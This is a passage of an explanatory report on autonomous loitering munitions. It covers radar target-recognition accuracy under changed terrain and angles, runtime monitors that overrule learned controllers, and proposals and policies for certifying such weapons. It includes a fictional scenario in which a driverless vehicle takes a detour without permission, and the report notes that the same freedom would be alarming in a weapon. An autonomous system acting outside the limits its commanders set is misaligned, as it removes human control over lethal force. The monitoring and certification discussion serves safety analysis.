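Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of that score depended on the vehicles by cutting the vehicle out of every picture, then training and testing a network on what was left. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It had learned which background went with which vehicle, much as the munition's recogniser might learn to associate tanks with mud.

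In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a Chinese team, Liu, Li and colleagues, built a harder set of radar images. They used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and from four angles above the horizon. They then tested ten recognition methods, first on images taken under the same conditions as the training set and then with one condition changed.

| What differed between training and test | Accuracy of the best method |
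|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% |
| Terrain (trained on open ground, tested in towns, factories and woods) | 33.6% |
| Direction from which the radar saw the vehicle (trained on one sixth of the circle, tested on the rest) | 29.0% |

Changes to the radar lowered scores somewhat, but new terrain and new angles lowered them drastically. The method that scored 96.4 per cent under familiar conditions scored only 19.5 per cent in new terrain. The best method in new terrain had scored 89.1 per cent under familiar conditions, so a buyer who chose the top scorer on the standard test would have picked the wrong method for new terrain.

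Shaya repeated the terrain test with a different training method. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent on familiar ground to 22.8 per cent on new ground. Training and testing on pictures without the background raised accuracy on new ground to 30.8 per cent, so background cues that had helped on familiar ground were lowering accuracy elsewhere.

More worryingly, gaps in the training pictures can make a network mistake one type of vehicle for another. In one of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on pictures of 30 types of vehicle from both a low and a steep angle, and of ten other types only from the low one. When tested on those ten from the steep angle, it identified 9 per cent of them correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types. If it had been trained on no steep-angle pictures, it would have got 22.4 per cent right. Shaya suggests that the network used the steep angle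 itself as evidence of vehicle type. An army that photographs tanks from every direction but tractors only from the roadside could create this kind of gap, and its network could then mistake tractors seen from other directions for tanks.

These percentages do not transfer directly to the munition, which only has to tell armoured vehicles from everything else. The experiments count confusing one minibus with another as an error, but that mistake would hurt nobody. Radar pictures also change with the viewing angle in ways that photographs do not. The traffic-sign networks from VNN-COMP, which use ordinary photographs, lost less accuracy. The most accurate one scored 96 per cent on German signs, 88 per cent on matching Belgian signs and 82 per cent on matching Chinese ones.

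Even a moderate loss of accuracy could matter a great deal, though. If the munition's recogniser wrongly nominated one civilian vehicle in 10,000 in the summer fields where its developers tested it, but one in 100 in a snowy town, the share of attacks that were wrong in the example with five tanks would rise from 0.4 to 30 per cent. The 30,000 clean trials would still be valid for summer fields, but nobody could tell from them that the error rate was higher in the town.

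### Weather, camouflage and decoys

Public measurements are much scarcer for some of the conditions that soldiers would ask about first. Liu and colleagues mostly flew at night in light winds and without rain, so their results show little about bad weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists camouflage and partly hidden vehicles among the things that alter a target's radar picture and make recognition difficult. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a newer model, tested on twelve sets of radar pictures, as stable under the grainy noise typical of radar. It does not claim the same stability when the sensor, resolution or viewing geometry changes, or when a scene changes over time.

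Armed forces may well have better figures that they keep secret so that enemies don't learn what works. But an outside authority cannot rely on evidence it has not seen.

Hiding and deception also cause different errors, with different consequences. When camouflage makes the recogniser miss a tank, the attacker mainly loses an opportunity. An attack on a decoy that the recogniser has accepted wastes a warhead, and may kill people if the decoy stands near houses. Testers cannot measure a fixed rate for either error, because the enemy decides how often each occurs and can change that after the test.

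### What simulated pictures add

Collecting real pictures is slow. Liu and colleagues needed eight people over six months to gather theirs and another sixteen for about four months to label and check them. Simulation can take seconds to produce a picture of a school bus in fog, or of a tractor from an angle no drone has flown. It also lets testers change one condition at a time and repeat whole flights, including ones too dangerous to try with a live warhead.

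*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a recent attempt to train recognisers on simulated radar pictures. A radar picture of a vehicle depends partly on echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so a simulator has to assume a shape for the ground. A recogniser trained on only one surface may learn that surface too. The researchers simulated each vehicle on nine surfaces and mixed them at random during training, and their models reached 87 per cent accuracy. However, their comparison of how well models coped with different surfaces used test pictures from the simulator. It shows that the models can handle the kind of variation the simulator produces, but real ground may vary in other ways.

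Liu and colleagues list differences between simulated and real radar images in the background, the way vehicles reflect the signal, and the graininess of the image. They also found that blanking out part of the image, the usual way to simulate a partly hidden vehicle, does not resemble the effect of a real building or tree in the way.

The same caution applies to the statistics. Thirty thousand trials on simulated tractors without an error show that the recogniser wrongly nominates fewer than one simulated tractor in 10,000. To draw conclusions about real tractors, the testers have to compare its performance on real and simulated vehicles. They might photograph 1,000 real vehicles and simulate the same vehicles in the same places. If the recogniser made eight mistakes on the photographs and two on the simulated versions, the simulator would make the weapon look about four times as safe as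 it is. Even a close match would apply only to the conditions the testers had photographed.

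## Limiting a learned component with monitors and boundaries

Engineers cannot test learned aircraft controllers in every condition either, so many leave the controller unverified and verify a simpler system that can overrule it. They call this runtime assurance. It can guard against several of the munition's hazards, but not against an attack on the wrong object.

### How the monitor takes over

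The best-known version of runtime assurance is the simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the method, it works like this:

1. A complex function, such as a learned flight controller, sends commands to the aircraft. Nobody has verified it.
2. A runtime monitor, which engineers have verified in the ordinary way, keeps checking readings such as position, speed and altitude.
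3. If the readings cross a threshold, a switch disconnects the complex function and connects a backup.
4. The backup performs a simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from a boundary. The complex function may get control back once the danger has passed.

The threshold is hard to set because an aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

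Suppose the munition is flying at 30 metres a second straight towards the edge of its square, and the backup is a turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of a level turn is

*R* = *v*² ÷ (*g* × tan φ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and φ is the bank angle. The radius is 92 metres, which is also how much closer the munition gets to the edge before it flies parallel to it. A one-second delay adds 30 metres, and a tailwind of 10 metres a second adds about 60 more. A threshold 200 metres inside each edge would leave a little to spare. It would also confine normal flight to a square of 4.6 by 4.6 km, about 85 per cent of the permitted area.

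The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex function works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when that function changes. Ukrainian developers could retrain a recogniser to deal with new camouflage and keep the same verified boundary. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the complex function.

Researchers are trying to loosen the limits on the complex function. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the system switches between several backups, which enlarges the region in which a robot's learned controller may operate. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one of its case studies,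 F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Both methods need a numerical definition of danger, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM International has turned the method into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses it. It might reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, or compare two independent measurements of the same motion. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

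For a weapon, the standard's most important requirement is that the system operate only in conditions where a verified monitor can detect misbehaviour and a verified backup can keep the aircraft safe. The designer works out both sets of conditions. For example, even if a geofence monitor works everywhere, the aircraft may not fly in a canyon too narrow for the backup turn.

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains that the monitor and backup need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If an attack on a school bus counts as catastrophic, a monitor meant to prevent it must meet level A. The paper lists duration, altitude, speed and area among the things designers can limit this way. In one of its examples, a German cargo drone project, the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area.

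### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a runtime assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In this system, the pilot fills the role of the unverified complex function. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS performs the manoeuvre.

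In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The saves are firmer evidence than the 98 per cent figure, which describes what the system should be able to do.

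The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover.

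Auto GCAS has a relatively well-defined task, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and an engineer can calculate whether a given flight path will hit it.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Developers first loaded AI agents onto it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had learned to dogfight on their own in billions of simulations. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that agents in earlier simulations had won all five fights against human pilots, but nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, such as the limits that keep a pilot from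 breaking the jet.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The developers had added safety algorithms, and the tests began with defensive manoeuvres before the two jets flew at each other nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to take over. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

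The laboratory counts 21 test flights, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of testing. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that safety pilots need to intervene in fewer than about one flight in seven. The flights show that a learned controller can fly safely with people ready to take over, but they give little idea of how safely it would fly without them.

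A year later, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the same aircraft. Their system does not switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control. A human pilot tried to fly through a geofence, a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and to exceed 4 g. The system completed all 14 test points. But the jet overshot the g limits by fractions of a g because the researchers had used a simplified model of how it responds to commands. Their model also left out wind.

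No learned controller flew in those tests, but a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a monitor in a simulation of the X-62A avoiding another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) proposed a geofence, collision avoidance and a human safety pilot for a hypothetical flight test of a learned controller, with separate tests of the monitor using a scripted controller. All these limits concern where the aircraft goes and how hard it manoeuvres.

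### Limits that engineers could verify on the munition

The munition could have monitors of the same kind, and they would enforce most of the limits that the Geneva texts call for.

| Limit | What the monitor checks | Backup | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Predicted flight path and point of impact | Turn back or abort the dive | False satellite signals can shift the measured position |
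| Time | Clock | Block new dives, then disarm | The warhead still has to come down somewhere |
| Number of attacks | Dives started | Disarm the remaining munitions | A limit shared by several munitions needs a radio link |
| Altitude | Height and rate of descent | Pull up | Too late near the ground |
| Abort link | A regular signal from the supervisor's station | Abort the dive if the signal stops | Jamming prevents attacks |

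Engineers can turn each row into requirements, code and tests, as they did for the 30-minute limit. If ten munitions share a limit of three attacks and might lose contact with one another, the commander can keep to the limit by launching only three of them.

The altitude row shows why the backup needs as much analysis as the monitor. Suppose the munition dives at 60 metres a second at an angle of 45 degrees and can pull up at 3 g. It loses about 20 metres during a half-second delay before the pull-up and another 55 while levelling out. Below about 75 metres it cannot avoid the ground, so the last useful abort comes nearly two seconds before impact. The supervisor who needed all 20 seconds to stop a wrong attack would be too late.

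A smaller area can also reduce the number of wrong attacks. In the earlier example, with 200 civilian vehicles and 5 tanks in the square, about 30 per cent of attacks were wrong. If a scout has found all five tanks in one corner, the operator could draw a square with sides half as long. If that square contained a quarter of the civilian vehicles, about 10 per cent of attacks would be wrong. The improvement comes from the scout's information, and it disappears if the tanks leave the smaller square before the munition arrives.

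### Why a simple monitor cannot check the target

Auto GCAS can use a map of the ground, but no map shows the location of every tractor. A monitor could detect that the recogniser had mistaken a tractor for a tank only by recognising the tractor independently. If a simple, verified function could do that reliably, the developers would use it instead of the recogniser. Runtime assurance therefore cannot protect the choice of target under F3269's coverage rule.

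Simple checks can still rule out some mistakes. A monitor could reject any target shorter than five metres, which would exclude people and most cars, or any target within 200 metres of a school on a list of protected places. Neither check would protect a school bus travelling far from a listed school.

A monitor can also keep the recogniser within some of the conditions its developers tested. Liu and colleagues found that radar recognisers did much worse when the radar viewed vehicles from a steeper angle than in training. The munition can calculate that angle from its height and its distance to the target, and block an attack if the angle is outside the tested range. It has no equally simple measurement for smoke, fresh snow or a new kind of camouflage.

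### A second sensor, abstention and unfamiliar pictures

The developers could add a different kind of sensor and require both to agree. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated faults and design errors common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces shared failures. Suppose the munition's radar accepts 95 per cent of the tanks that the camera nominates, but only 10 per cent of the civilian vehicles that the camera mistakes for tanks. In the original square, the share of attacks on wrong targets would fall from 30 to 4 per cent. If the radar instead accepted half of those civilian vehicles, the share would fall only to 18 per cent. This could happen if both sets of training data contained the same labelling mistakes, or if the enemy built a decoy that worked on both sensors.

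*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) combines cameras with radar in its example of an autonomous ship that avoids collisions. It also recommends restricting where such systems operate, having simpler systems check their decisions, and providing a fallback. However, a ship can steer around an obstacle without identifying it exactly, while the munition must identify an object before it may attack.

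The munition can also abstain when the recogniser is uncertain. It might attack automatically only above a score of 0.95 and refer scores between 0.8 and 0.95 to the supervisor, although it would still attack a tractor that scored 0.97. If this removed 60 per cent of the wrong nominations and 20 per cent of the correct ones from automatic attack, about 17 per cent of the remaining automatic attacks would be wrong.

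Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar pictures. One method compares the numbers that the recogniser calculates inside its network for a new picture with those it calculated for the training pictures. If they differ too much, the munition holds fire. No armed force appears to have published how well this works in a targeting system, and even a high detection rate might not make the remaining attacks more accurate. Suppose a munition whose recogniser was trained on summer pictures flies over a snowy town, where 30 per cent of its attacks would be wrong. The detector flags 80 per cent of the snowy pictures, at the same rate for tanks as for tractors. The munition then makes 80 per cent fewer attacks, but 30 per cent of those it still makes are wrong.

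The detector can also share the recogniser's blind spots. If the network has learned to ignore the difference between a gun and a raised front loader, its internal numbers may look familiar for both. Testers can measure the detector only on the kinds of unfamiliar picture they have thought of. The recogniser may also misidentify something in a familiar picture, such as an ordinary tractor in a summer field.

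All three remedies are worth having, but each needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the recogniser. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University consider full safety assurance unattainable because nobody can predict how an autonomous system will respond to novel situations. They expect that some systems will never be certified, and want developers to ask early whether a task needs autonomy at all.

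### When holding fire is safe

A monitor needs a safe state to switch the system to. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, and the munition can hold fire. Holding fire protects the tractor driver, provided the munition later disarms itself and comes down where it will not hurt anyone.

Holding fire may not be safe for the people a weapon defends. If a ship's gun holds fire on an approaching missile because its software is uncertain, the crew may die, since they may have only seconds and no other defence. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should stay open at the slightest suspicion that someone is in the way, because a delayed passenger can almost always take the stairs. A munition that searches for tanks is usually more like the lift, because the attacker can try again.

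The type of weapon alone does not determine the right default, though, because troops whom the tanks are about to overrun would also be harmed if the munition failed to attack. A commander can often plan for this by giving the troops other weapons, while the tractor driver can do nothing about a false engagement. This difference is a good reason to make holding fire the default for the munition, but it does not justify the same default for every defensive weapon.

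Jamming forces a similar choice. A monitor can easily detect that the supervisor's signal has stopped, but it cannot restore the link. If the munition then continues its attack, the enemy can remove the supervisor's veto by jamming. If it aborts, the veto is preserved, but the enemy can protect its tanks by jamming, which armies adopted terminal guidance largely to prevent. Engineers can verify that the munition aborts when the signal stops. However, receiving the signal shows only that the link works, and the supervisor may not be watching the attack.

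### Which claims about human control the boundaries support

These boundaries most strongly support the claim that a supervisor can stop the weapon. If the munition aborts automatically when the link fails, testers can measure how reliably it breaks off an attack, including under jamming, and state the height below which it no longer can.

A monitor could also enforce a 45-second wait before each strike and limit each supervisor to two munitions, so that supervisors have time to check each target. Trials would still have to show that supervisors notice wrong targets in that time.

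The operator can predict that the weapon will cause at most one explosion, inside the square, within 30 minutes and away from the listed schools. If soldiers have confirmed that the area is empty of civilians, that may be nearly all the operator needs to know. Near a village it is not enough, because the operator still cannot tell which vehicle the munition will hit.

Operators can learn these limits more easily than the recogniser's behaviour, but knowing the limits does not help them predict which tractor will score above 0.8. There is also a record of who set the limits, so a court could ask why an officer drew the square around a village, even if nobody could explain why the recogniser selected a particular tractor there.

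## Approval before deployment as a form of human control

Even when a weapon's boundaries have been verified, the recogniser still selects the target. If the supervisor cannot reliably correct that choice during the flight, people can exercise control earlier, by deciding whether the weapon is good enough to use and whether to send it on a particular mission. Several writers argue that these decisions matter more than a last-minute veto.

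### Cummings's case for certification

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". She first argues that the older phrase is vague. Control might mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. She sees little meaning in a launch from that distance, and thinks people are likely to fail at watching the weapon until impact.

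Cummings's evidence includes a friendly-fire attack in April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. The pilots had identified the target and chosen to fire, so humans controlled the attack in the usual sense. Cummings blames time pressure, which makes people overlook relevant information.

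Cummings then divides targets by how uncertain they are. For a fixed building, analysts choose the target days or weeks ahead and a senior official approves it with lawyers' advice. The pilot mainly has to carry the bomb to the release point, and a Tomahawk cruise missile does that better. The missile compares the scene below with a stored digital map and can hit within metres of its target from over 1,000 miles away. For moving targets that appear suddenly, she considered machine vision far too unreliable. A network that recognised a school bus on the road could fail when the bus lay on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions.

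Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate. Developers would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use any weapon that passed.

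Her other combat example somewhat weakens this argument. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied coordinates for the wrong building, about 500 yards from the warehouse it meant to target, and the review process did not catch the mistake. Cummings points out that accountability was at least clear. But the advance approval itself failed, and a Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit the embassy just as precisely.

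The Tomahawk is also easy to certify. As Cummings notes, its scene matching does not use machine learning, and engineers can check the missile's performance against the map. The developers of the munition's recogniser have no equivalent map of tanks to check it against, so they would have to rely on the comparison with people.

That comparison takes much more testing if there is no agreed figure for human error. If everyone agreed that trained observers wrongly pick out one civilian vehicle in 100, then 300 trials without an error would show that the recogniser does better. Otherwise, testers would have to measure both. Suppose people are wrong about one vehicle in 100 and the recogniser about one in 200. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need to test each on about 3,700 vehicles. Human performance also changes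 with fatigue and fear, so a figure from a quiet training range would be a poor guide to how pilots perform on patrol.

Even if a machine makes fewer errors than people in a fair comparison, using it may not reduce the harm. If it makes half as many errors per decision, but an army uses it for ten times as many decisions, the army will attack five times as many wrong targets.

### Borrowing from military airworthiness

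Cummings leaves open who would run the certification. Keith Fugger, a Canadian major, suggested an answer in *Borrowing from Airworthiness* (2020), a paper for the Canadian Forces College. Canada's armed forces already approve their own aircraft. The head of the air force is the overall airworthiness authority. Under that officer, a technical authority is responsible for design and maintenance, and an operational authority for flying and training. A separate authority investigates accidents. Only authorised people in accredited organisations may do the work, using approved procedures and accepted standards.

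Fugger would create a similar structure for autonomous weapons under a senior officer. A technical authority would confirm that developers had built the algorithm correctly, which is verification. This authority would be a civilian because military staff change jobs too often to maintain the expertise. Operational authorities in the navy, army, air force and special forces would confirm that the weapon was right for its task, which is validation. The existing authorities would remain responsible for the aircraft, ship or vehicle that carried the algorithm.

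The most useful practice he borrows is formal risk acceptance. Staff estimate the probability and consequences of each hazard, list ways to reduce it, and send the result to someone with the authority to accept that level of risk. In the example with 200 civilian vehicles and five tanks, an officer would have to sign a form accepting that about two attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. This would help to meet the tracing condition, since a named person would know what the weapon might do and accept responsibility for it.

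But the procedure sets no limit on the risk. Canadian commanders may already reduce aviation safety to meet the needs of a mission if a competent authority documents and accepts the reduction. Fugger would likewise let a commander with sufficient authority accept an extremely high risk for a large enough military advantage. The form's value also depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If nobody has tested the recogniser in snow, the probability on the form is a guess regardless of who signs it.

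### Deveraux's four pillars

Brennan Deveraux uses the word "certification" for people instead of weapons. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), written for the US Army War College, he argues that Pentagon policy explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but hardly tells a commander when to use one. His framework has four pillars:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for and operate the weapons earn a qualification, through coursework and assessed simulated missions.
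- **Authority:** policy states which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that operate deep in enemy territory, and a battalion the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** commanders work through a checklist of target types, flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** the military investigates unintended engagements and records them in a shared database, as it does with aviation mishaps.

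If a trained staff plans a lawful attack and a commander approves it, Deveraux would count this as appropriate human judgement, even if nobody can intervene after launch.

The database could be particularly valuable for a learned recogniser, because units would report failures in conditions that no tester had tried. One of his possible restrictions would forbid attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. This rule could protect tractors and school buses, which have wheels, only if the munition's recogniser could tell wheels from tracks.

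Deveraux also discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that a robot able to recognise combatants might still not recognise legitimate targets, because legitimacy depends on context. Deveraux replies that this is mostly a problem for attacks on people, and that armies need not use these weapons against soldiers on foot. He notes that Sparrow himself concedes robots could have ethical uses where surrender is seldom an issue. This reply is reasonable for a radar station but weaker for a tank, whose crew may be climbing out to surrender.

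His broadest claim, which the four pillars do not depend on, is less persuasive. He maintains that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. He would define the "loop" of human involvement so widely that no weapon could fall outside it, but a requirement that every possible weapon meets cannot help anyone decide which ones to approve.

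### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command* and would drop the word "control". They think it implies close supervision, which wastes the speed of an autonomous system and fails when an enemy cuts the communications link. They prefer mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed instructions fixed in advance, like those patients leave about their future medical care.

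In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks to be told about any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves this afterwards.

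The same freedom would be alarming in the munition, which might follow a tank out of its assigned square because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. Current American policy forbids this. As Deveraux explains, a weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits must get new instructions from a person, return to base or destroy itself.

Mission command among people depends on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that such trust does not apply to machines. In their scenario, the commander relies instead on confidence in the vehicle, which the army had trained, evaluated and certified for such missions months earlier. Engineers can verify that a munition stays inside a square, but one that could interpret its commander's intent would be harder to certify because they would have far more behaviour to examine.

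### Approving a type of weapon and judging an attack

All these proposals face the legal objection that a certifier approves a type of weapon for expected conditions, while the law requires a judgement about a particular attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An engineer who approves a weapon before deployment cannot know what will be at the target when an attack takes place.

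The earlier arithmetic supports the objection. With the same recogniser, the share of wrong attacks rose from 30 to 68 per cent when the square held one tank instead of five. No certificate for the weapon can include that share, because it depends on where and when the weapon is used.

Supporters can reply that approval depends on the commander's judgment as well as the certificate. The certificate states an error rate and the conditions in which it holds, and the commander then checks that those conditions apply and judges the mission. Artillery works in much the same way, since gunners often cannot see where their shells will land. Deveraux cites the American delegation's example, given in Geneva in 2018, of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a military objective, the commander can judge the attack before launch without knowing which part of it the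 weapon will hit. Under British policy since 2022, human involvement may consist of setting a weapon's operating limits instead of supervising it live.

The reply works well for the headquarters, but over farmland the commander's knowledge soon goes out of date. A school bus travelling at 36 km/h covers 18 km within the munition's 30-minute limit, so it could be far outside the square at launch and inside it later. Cutting the limit to five minutes would reduce that distance to 3 km. The duty to cancel an attack also depends on somebody learning of a mistake, which is unlikely once jamming has cut the video link.

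Approval before launch can amount to a judgement about a particular attack if the flight is short and the commander knows the area and the weapon's error rate in those conditions. Without that knowledge, the commander is approving a search for a target that nobody has yet assessed.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding.

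Senior reviewers check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and keeps each engagement within the intended time and area. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. If they change the weapon after operational testing, they must repeat enough of this work to show that the safety features still function. Lawyers also review the weapon. The senior review does not apply to some supervised defences, such as guns that protect ships from missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it for an urgent military need.

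The munition would need both approvals. But the directive sets no maximum rate of false engagements, so one panel might accept 300 trials without a false engagement and another might demand 30,000. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, by then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense and other outlets when the Pentagon issued the 2023 version.

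The directive also requires that the relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology. Deveraux doubts that this will remain feasible for machine learning, and expects a shift towards auditing after the event. Auditing a false engagement might help prevent another, but it happens too late to protect the people already targeted.

### How MIL-STD-882E treats software

The Pentagon's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, is more specific. It sorts software by how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. That category and the severity of a possible accident together determine how much work the developers must do. Any unintended death counts as catastrophic. The table shows the work required at that severity.

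| Category | Role of the software | Work required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, with time for an independent safeguard to step in | The same as for category 1 |
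| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant | Gives commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent safeguards | As above, but without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and gives no safety-related information | None |

The munition's supervisor needs all 20 seconds to stop a wrong attack, which suggests that category 1 applies. Arguing for category 2 would not save the developers any work, because both categories get the strictest treatment when a failure could kill someone.

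Software that only recommends targets may fall into category 3 or 4, since a person makes the decision. Its developers then have less analysis to do, even though the standard does not require a timed trial, like those in nuclear power, to show that the person would catch a wrong recommendation. An analyst who gets 100 proposals a day may not catch the wrong ones reliably.

Reading the recogniser's code reveals almost nothing about how it tells a tractor from a tank. If developers do not complete the required work, the standard classifies the remaining risk as high, and a senior acquisition official must decide whether to accept it. The weapon can therefore still be approved with incomplete evidence.

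### British policy and legal reviews

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers military AI from planning to disposal and requires teams to test systems throughout their lives and manage their ethical risks. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Like the American directive, JSP 936 mainly sets out a process and specifies who makes the decisions. It does not set a general limit on a target recogniser's error rate.

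Legal review is the only form of approval based in treaty law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. The treaty does not prescribe a method of review, and states rarely publish the results.

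According to the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, reviewers should consider the weapon's normal expected use. This is fairly easy for a rifle. For the munition, lawyers would need to know how often it attacks the wrong object and in what conditions, so they would depend on the testers for the most important facts. Retraining makes the review harder. If developers produced new weights every two weeks and each review took ten days, every version would be in service for only four days before developers produced the next one.

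### The overdue update of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which contains the American rules, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say what will change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Senator Gallego's office asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American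 troops.

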